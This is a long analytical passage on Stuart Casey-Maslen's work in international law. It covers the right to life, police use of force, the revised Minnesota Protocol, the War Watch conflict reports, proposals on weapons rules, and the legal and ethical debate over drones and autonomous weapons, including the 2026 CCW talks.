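In *The Right to Life under International Law* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Casey-Maslen moved from writing about particular weapons to writing about the right to life. Heyns wrote the foreword two months before his death. The book has chapters on war, policing, the death penalty, abortion, starvation, climate change and the autonomous use of force.

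International law forbids the "arbitrary" deprivation of life, so a lawyer has to ask whether someone was deprived of life and then whether that was arbitrary. In a general comment (United Nations, 2019), the UN Human Rights Committee treats fatal harm as a deprivation of life if it was intentional or if someone could have foreseen and prevented it, even if the harm resulted from an omission. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a test for arbitrariness in 2015, in a general comment whose drafting Heyns led. Under that test, which UNODC's *Arbitrary deprivation of life* (2018) reproduces, a killing is arbitrary if it violates international law or a stricter standard in the country's own law.

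National law can therefore add to the protection that international law gives but cannot reduce it. If a statute allows police to shoot any fleeing thief, an officer who does so commits no crime under national law, but the killing is still arbitrary under international law.

The state must therefore protect people, so far as it reasonably can, from killers unconnected to it. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities violate the right to life if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and fail to take reasonable steps against it. The state must also investigate every suspicious death, whether or not it suspects an official. The chapter on the right's content in *The Right to Life under International Law* treats this duty as integral to the right, at least when combined with the duty to protect.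 If a government does not find out how people die, it cannot prevent further deaths and can hide its own killings. The need to investigate is clearest when someone dies in custody, because the prison controls both the prisoner and the evidence. The Human Rights Committee therefore presumes that the state is responsible for an unnatural death in custody until a proper investigation shows otherwise.

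The manual's boldest claim is that the ban on arbitrary killing binds companies, armed groups and individuals as well as states. In *The Right to Life and the Responsibility of Individuals* (2021), Casey-Maslen and Heyns argued that the ban is a peremptory norm, one from which no state may depart, and that such norms bind all these parties. The Human Rights Committee has also treated the ban as peremptory. But the UN's International Law Commission left it out of its illustrative list of such norms in 2022, though it included the ban on torture. It is also hard to see an ordinary murder as a breach of international law by the murderer. International courts try individuals for killings that form part of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, and leave the rest to national courts.

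### Police force and suspicious deaths

Casey-Maslen had already written a book on policing with Sean Connolly, *Police Use of Force under International Law* (Cambridge University Press, 2017). Connolly's field is public policy on inequality and community safety, according to WOB's *Books by Stuart Casey-Maslen (University of Pretoria)*. In his later chapter for Viljoen and colleagues, Casey-Maslen set out five principles: legality, the familiar rules of necessity, proportionality and precaution, and accountability.

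Legality requires a country's statutes to limit police force to what international standards allow. Many former colonies still have laws from the early twentieth century or earlier that let an officer use "as much force as is necessary" and decide how much that is. Heyns argued that failing to pass an adequate law should itself count as a violation of the right to life, because it is too late to write one once a crowd has gathered.

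With Heyns and the researcher Thomas Probert, Casey-Maslen set up a website that describes the law on police use of force in all 197 states, grades each state with a traffic-light system and lists what it needs to change. A good grade does not show how officers behave, but the site also covers accountability, including whether an outside body oversees the police and how independent that body is.

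On a mission to India in 2012, Heyns met mortuary staff who relied on the Minnesota Protocol, a 1991 UN manual on investigating suspected unlawful killings. They told him it was important but out of date. It dated from a time when DNA evidence was barely known and digital cameras were new. Heyns brought together several dozen lawyers, investigators and forensic experts, who spent two years revising it. The UN human rights office published the new version in 2017. Casey-Maslen wrote about it in *The International Lawyer* in 2019 with Heyns, Probert and three others, including Morris Tidball-Binz, who later held Heyns's old post as special rapporteur.

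Under the revised protocol, the authorities must investigate a potentially unlawful death even if nobody complains. A police or army unit under suspicion may not investigate itself. Investigators have to identify the dead person, preserve the evidence, find witnesses, establish the cause, place and time of death, and determine who was responsible. If they decide against an autopsy, they should give written reasons, and a court should be able to review the decision. Forensic doctors paid by the police still owe their duty to justice.

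The Human Rights Committee has told states to follow the protocol, although it is not a treaty. The European Court also cited it in *Hanan v Germany* (2021), a case about a German-ordered airstrike in Afghanistan that killed the applicant's two sons. The court found that Germany had investigated the strike adequately.

Heyns also led work on the weapons that police use instead of guns. The Geneva Academy hosted the expert meetings, and the UN published the resulting guidance in 2020. Campaigners had hoped for more, but the drafters kept close to existing law so that manufacturers and police forces could not dismiss the text. They rejected spiked batons and blinding lasers outright. Much of the rest is practical. For instance, tear gas that lands behind a violent group may drive it towards the police. Casey-Maslen compiled an online collection of national laws on public assemblies in 2019,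 while Heyns was leading the Human Rights Committee's work on the right of peaceful assembly. Under the text the committee adopted in 2020, police must never use firearms simply to disperse a crowd.

### Other books

Casey-Maslen published at least nine other books on international law between 2018 and 2025.

| Year | Title | Publisher | Authorship | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Hague Law Interpreted* | Hart | with Steven Haines | conduct of hostilities |
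| 2018 | *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* | Brill | co-written | unmanned weapons |
| 2020 | *Jus ad Bellum* | Hart | sole author | use of force between states |
| 2021 | *Arms Control and Disarmament Law* | Oxford | sole author | weapons treaties |
| 2021 | *Nuclear Weapons: Law, Policy and Practice* | Cambridge | sole author | nuclear weapons |
| 2022 | *The Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions in Context* | Oxford | co-written | the main IHL treaties since 1949 |
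| 2022 | *International Law and Policy on the Protection of Civilians* | Cambridge | co-written | civilians in armed conflict |
| 2023 | *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention: A Commentary* | Oxford | sole author | the landmine treaty |
| 2024 | *International Counterterrorism Law* | Cambridge | sole author | terrorism in peace and war |

Casey-Maslen continued to survey national law worldwide, covering the terrorism legislation of all 197 states in *International Counterterrorism Law* (2024) and using the same approach for his 2025 book on torture, also from Cambridge. In *The Prohibition of Torture and Ill-Treatment under International Law*, a post introducing the torture book, Casey-Maslen (2025) reported that fewer than eighty states define torture in terms close to those of the 1984 UN convention. The convention defines torture as severe pain or suffering inflicted intentionally, for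 a purpose such as extracting a confession, with an official's involvement or consent. Where national law has no such crime, prosecutors may have to charge a torturer with assault, which can carry a much lighter sentence.

He saw some hope in universal jurisdiction, which the drafters of the landmine treaty had dropped in 1997. In 2020 a German court began trying two former Syrian officials over torture in Damascus, and convicted both. One witness, Wassim Mukdad, was a musician who had told his jailers only that he was a doctor. He lay on his hands to protect them during the beatings, and he now plays the oud in Germany.

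## War Watch and his views on drones and autonomous weapons

Casey-Maslen returned to the Geneva Academy to work on IHL in Focus, a project that assesses how parties to armed conflicts treat civilians. Geneva Academy's *IHL in Focus* lists him as the project's special advisor, but his start date is unconfirmed. The project began in 2023, and its first report covered 22 conflicts between July 2023 and June 2024, according to Geneva Academy's *IHL in Focus Annual Report*. Casey-Maslen was lead author of the second report, which the Academy launched in Brussels on 2 February 2026. The EU's crisis management commissioner, Hadja Lahbib, and Oxfam co-hosted the launch, according to Geneva Academy's *EU Commissioner backs new report warning of rampant impunity for IHL violations* (2026).

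By then the Academy had combined the project with RULAC, its older database of conflict classifications, on a website called War Watch. Geneva Academy's *War WATCH* (2025) counts 112 armed conflicts: 78 non-international ones and 34 between states, including nine military occupations. Researchers use public sources to identify the parties to each conflict and classify it. If there has been fighting in the current year, they also assess the harm to civilians. The EU's humanitarian department and the Swiss development agency pay for the work, and the Academy says they do not influence its conclusions.

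In a Lawfare podcast interview (Voss, Casey-Maslen and Patja, *The State of IHL*, 2026), Casey-Maslen explained why a university institute should do this. The ICRC knows a great deal about violations, but its confidentiality rules prevent it from naming those responsible. The UN investigates some conflicts, but governments can put pressure on it. An academic institution with the evidence can publish it.

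### What the 2026 report found

Geneva Academy's *War Watch IHL in Focus Report* (2026) profiles 23 situations of armed conflict between July 2024 and December 2025. Each profile first establishes which conflicts were under way, since one country can have several at once, and then describes attacks on civilians, attacks on homes, hospitals and other civilian objects, and the treatment of detainees. The report gives examples of violations rather than a full count, so readers cannot tell from it which army broke the law most often.

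The conflicts killed more than 100,000 civilians in those 18 months, according to accounts of the report in Arab News' *International law at ‘breaking point’ amid ‘epidemic’ of conflicts* (2026) and the Irish Examiner's *International law meant to limit effects of war at breaking point*. The dead included 18,592 children in Gaza.

Other findings concern people with special legal protection. JURIST's *Threats to journalists and aid workers on the rise across conflict zones* (2026) reports that aircraft repeatedly struck clinics and hospitals in Myanmar. Geneva Academy's *New IHL in Focus Report* cites a record 127 journalists and media workers killed by late 2025, mostly in connection with Gaza, and 329 humanitarian workers killed in 2025, down from 385 the year before. Casey-Maslen singled out two trends, sexual violence and armed drones. He described gang rapes in the streets in Sudan, and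 wrote elsewhere that victims of sexual violence in current wars included children as young as one.

The report attributes the finding that Israel committed genocide in Gaza to a UN Commission of Inquiry. Israel rejected the finding as false and called for the commission's abolition. It says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence and tries to limit harm to civilians. In an opinion article two weeks after the report's launch, Casey-Maslen wrote of "genocidal violence in Gaza" without attribution. The report also describes the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, as exterminating members of three ethnic groups after it captured El Fasher in October 2025. The paramilitary group's leader acknowledged abuses in the city and promised an investigation.

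The report also classifies the violence in Haiti as an armed conflict for the first time, between the authorities and Viv Ansanm, a coalition of gangs that controls Port-au-Prince. Prosecutors can now treat serious abuses there as possible war crimes, but the security forces also have more freedom to kill. The armed conflict finding that Casey-Maslen defended for Mexico in 2012 had the same drawback. In February 2026 the War Watch team was starting work on Mexico again.

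In its best-known sentence, the report describes IHL as "at a critical breaking point". Casey-Maslen told Voss and colleagues that there had never been a golden age of compliance, but that over about twenty years serious violations had come to seem almost normal. His judgement is plausible, given that he has followed these wars throughout, but the series goes back only to 2023 and cannot measure a twenty-year decline.

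### Proposals for new rules

In the IPS opinion article *International Humanitarian Law is at Breaking Point* (2026), Casey-Maslen blamed political choice more than gaps in the law, but he also thinks some of the rules are too weak. The main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, dates from 1977, before most armies had guided bombs. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. He finds it unclear how much harm that allows and how close to its target a weapon has to land. An air force can therefore still drop unguided bombs from 45,000 feet, and gunners can fire into a town from 50 kilometres away, without necessarily breaking the law.

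He would allow only precision-guided weapons from the air, at least over populated areas, and would also restrict inaccurate artillery. In 2022, more than 80 governments endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in towns, which he considers a helpful start. But it names no specific weapons, and he would have liked it to rule out firing multiple-barrel rocket launchers into populated areas.

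A guided bomb can still be aimed at an unlawful target, however, and a large one can flatten the houses around a lawful target. American intelligence reportedly estimated in late 2023 that 40 to 45 per cent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided. By that estimate, more than half were guided, and the civilian death toll was still enormous. Casey-Maslen's own example of Russian drone operators hunting civilians in Kherson also shows that precise weapons can be used unlawfully. A precision rule would reduce deaths caused by inaccuracy, and he claimed only that it would make a "measurable difference". Poorer armies might once have objected to the cost, but cheap armed quadcopters have weakened that argument.

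He also wants states to outlaw incendiary weapons such as napalm and thermite, and to deal with white phosphorus, which burns on contact with air. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts the use of incendiaries near civilians, but more strictly when aircraft drop them than when artillery fires them. It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so an army can say that a white phosphorus shell is primarily for making smoke. The ICRC had feared the same evasion in 1996, when states put the words "primarily designed" into the CCW's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

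Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* also calls for stronger law, but finds existing law less permissive. It says that bursting white phosphorus shells over populated areas is indiscriminate and therefore already illegal, and accuses Israel of doing so in southern Lebanon from 2023 to 2026. Israel says it uses such shells lawfully, for smokescreens. Human Rights Watch's position is compatible with Casey-Maslen's, because a weapon can be legal in itself but illegal to use in most of the places where an army would want to use it. With a ban, investigators would not have to argue about whether each attack was legal.

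He proposed regulating anti-vehicle mines rather than banning them. Either a school bus or a tank can set off these mines, and they can go on killing for decades. He would require a mechanism that deactivates them after a time. The CCW's amended mines protocol requires this for anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance, but only "to the extent feasible", and does not require it for those laid by hand.

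### Withdrawals from the mine ban, and Arms TRACK

He was asking for tighter rules on one kind of mine just as some governments were abandoning the ban on anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, six days before Lawfare released the interview. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Ukraine cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, so it has announced that it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

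Casey-Maslen called the withdrawals sad and moved on to anti-vehicle mines. He did not address the five governments' argument that they need the weapon to slow a Russian invasion, though his 2004 commentary discussed the usefulness of mines to armies. All five withdrew lawfully, which makes the precedent harder to condemn than a violation would be.

Since March 2026 he has led a project on arms exports. The Arms Trade Treaty requires exporters to assess the risk that a buyer will misuse weapons, but he complained in his opinion article that governments often let strategic interests override the assessment. Geneva Academy's *Arms TRACK* (2026) describes a planned website in two parts. The first is a catalogue of weapons, with details such as how accurate each type is and whether it scatters fragments or starts fires. The second assesses how each importing country's army and police behave.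 An official considering a sale of rocket artillery, for example, could check both the weapon's accuracy and the buyer's record with it.

The site will use traffic-light alerts, as his earlier website on police use of force does, and will eventually cover 197 states, according to Geneva Academy's *Launch of Arms TRACK*. The Academy planned to launch it online after the summer of 2026, but the launch is unconfirmed.

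Better information may make it harder for governments to claim ignorance, but it will not by itself change the mind of one that already knows what its customer does. If a government were accused of breaking the treaty's ban on knowingly supplying arms for atrocities, a public assessment of the buyer would be evidence of what its officials could have known. The United States and Russia have not ratified the treaty, so the site can only inform their decisions.

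### From remote control to autonomy

Casey-Maslen wrote about the misuse of precise weapons long before the war in Ukraine. In *Pandora's box* (2013), an article for the ICRC's journal, he called armed drones a major threat to the ban on force between states and to human rights. At the time, the United States was using them against suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

His argument depends on where a drone strike takes place. On a battlefield, a drone may well satisfy the IHL rules on distinguishing fighters from civilians and on proportionality, because its operator can watch a target for hours before firing. He foresaw more difficulty in holding someone criminally responsible for an unlawful strike. Away from a battlefield, the stricter rules for law enforcement apply, which allow intentional killing only to protect life. Drone strikes there will often violate human rights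 law, because a drone cannot arrest anyone and a man asleep in a house or driving along a road is seldom about to kill.

American officials disputed this premise. They held that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its allies that was not confined to one country, and that it could act in self-defence where the local government was unable or unwilling to address the threat. If they were right, IHL rather than the police standard governed many of the strikes. Casey-Maslen's position depends on a geographical limit to armed conflict, which the treaties do not clearly define.

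*Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law*, the 2018 book he wrote with Maziar Homayounnejad, Hilary Stauffer and Nathalie Weizmann, extended the subject beyond aircraft. By then lawyers were arguing less about remote control than about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

In *Autonomous Use of Force*, a chapter of their manual on the right to life, Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021) asked whether anyone can be certain that autonomous weapons would be "unequivocally negative" for the right to life in war. That standard is hard for opponents to meet. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, none of which affects a machine. If autonomous weapons made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, a complete ban could lead to more deaths. The chapter also covers policing, where the case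 for autonomy is weaker because an officer has to judge whether a particular person is an imminent danger and stop using force as soon as the danger passes.

### The February 2026 interview

Casey-Maslen's most recent account of the subject, in the Lawfare interview, starts from the war in Ukraine. Drone pilots steer by a signal that both armies have learned to jam. A drone that can find and attack its own target does not need the signal, so he expects jamming to lead "inexorably" to full autonomy. He is probably right about the direction, but "inexorably" goes too far, because both sides also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect. These drones keep a person in control, though the cable limits their range.

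Casey-Maslen does not think that autonomy makes a weapon unlawful in itself, but he named two judgements that he thinks an algorithm cannot make. One is accepting a surrender, which matters because IHL forbids attacking anyone who has clearly given up. The other is deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. Civilians lose their protection only while they do so, and a man on a roof with a telephone may be directing mortar fire or making a personal call.

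These two limits restrict lawful use more than his first statement might suggest. If an algorithm can never make either judgement, an army could lawfully use the weapon only where neither is likely to be needed, for example against incoming missiles or uncrewed vehicles. In residential areas, where most of the civilians in the War Watch report died, both are needed all the time. An artillery shell cannot accept a surrender either, but a person chooses its target shortly before it lands, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose its target long after the last human decision.

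Casey-Maslen was more hopeful about the software, which programmers could make more protective than the law requires. They could, for example, limit a drone to attacking tanks and have it break off whenever a person on foot comes near. But an army could also let it attack anyone it detects in a populated area, and he expected that to cause a massive increase in serious violations. Voss pointed out that outsiders cannot see the code and so may not know which rules a drone follows. Casey-Maslen agreed, and added that targeting civilians is foolish even in military terms, since bombing cities in the Second World War did not make either side give in.

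As for prohibition, he said that anyone expecting a sudden ban on fully autonomous weapons was "not living in the real world".

### Arguments for a ban

Heyns had made a different argument in 2013, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings. He asked states to suspend the development and use of lethal robots until they had agreed on rules. He accepted that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, but thought this might not be enough. He argued that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that its victim has no one to appeal to for mercy. In his view, letting a machine decide who dies treats a person as an object, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

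The ICRC takes a similar view. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving such decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral red line, however much the technology improves.

The dignity argument therefore does not answer the 2021 chapter's question, which is about lives and depends on evidence. It also has its own difficulties. A soldier killed by a shell fired from 30 kilometres away has nobody to plead with either, and IHL has never required that he should. A parent whose child survived because a machine was more accurate might not feel that the machine had offended anyone's dignity. The argument is strongest for killings where a person would have had a real chance to hold back, such as at a checkpoint or during an arrest.

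Human Rights Watch has called for a treaty since 2012, largely on legal grounds. It argues that weighing civilian lives against a military advantage requires human judgement, and that when a machine gets this wrong there may be nobody to punish, because the commander may not have foreseen the attack and the programmer may never have intended one. Hinds answers, correctly, that the commander remains accountable in law. But a war crimes court usually needs proof of what the commander knew or intended, and the software makes this harder to show. Casey-Maslen raised the same problem about drones in 2013, and in 2026 he called for stronger means of investigating and prosecuting autonomous attacks, but he did not explain how prosecutors would overcome this problem.

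The UN Human Rights Committee took a position between his and the campaigners' in its general comment on the right to life. It said states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life and other relevant law. In 2024 Yuval Shany, the rapporteur for that text, described the relationship between these weapons and the right to life as complicated. The committee puts the burden of proof on the army that wants the weapon, rather than on those who want a ban, as the 2021 chapter's question does. This difference matters a great deal because there is little public evidence about how the systems perform.

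### Whether his pessimism is consistent

In the same conversation, Casey-Maslen was far more hopeful about other treaties. Asked whether new rules were feasible, he pointed out that the Cuban missile crisis had led to a partial ban on nuclear tests and then to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He said that it is never a good time, but that it is always a good time to try.

The two attitudes are hard to reconcile if a ban has to include the major powers. They did not join the landmine treaty or the nuclear ban that he helped Austria negotiate and then defended. Like the autonomous weapons he criticised, anti-personnel mines cannot recognise a surrender or tell a farmer from a soldier, and more than 120 states gave them up anyway.

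Two differences between mines and autonomous weapons do support him. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they would find it harder to detect a software update that makes a remotely piloted drone autonomous. Armies also regard autonomy as the future of warfare, whereas by 1997 many had come to see anti-personnel mines as dispensable.

His disagreement with the campaigners is also smaller than his remark about the real world implies. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want to ban only those autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can adequately control, and to regulate the rest. That resembles his proposals for bombs and anti-vehicle mines, which would keep the weapons legal but limit their design or where an army may use them. He did not propose such a treaty for autonomous weapons in the interview, although his two examples of what an algorithm cannot do would be good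 reasons for one.

States discussed autonomous weapons in November 2026 at a review conference of the CCW, the convention whose landmine talks Casey-Maslen had attended for UNICEF thirty years earlier. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the week. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines.

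At 4.30 on the morning of 21 November, delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and NPR. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

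The result supports Casey-Maslen's doubt about a sudden ban, and even more his old complaint about consensus. The states that want binding rules could still follow Canada's 1996 approach to landmines and negotiate a treaty among themselves, without Russia or the United States.
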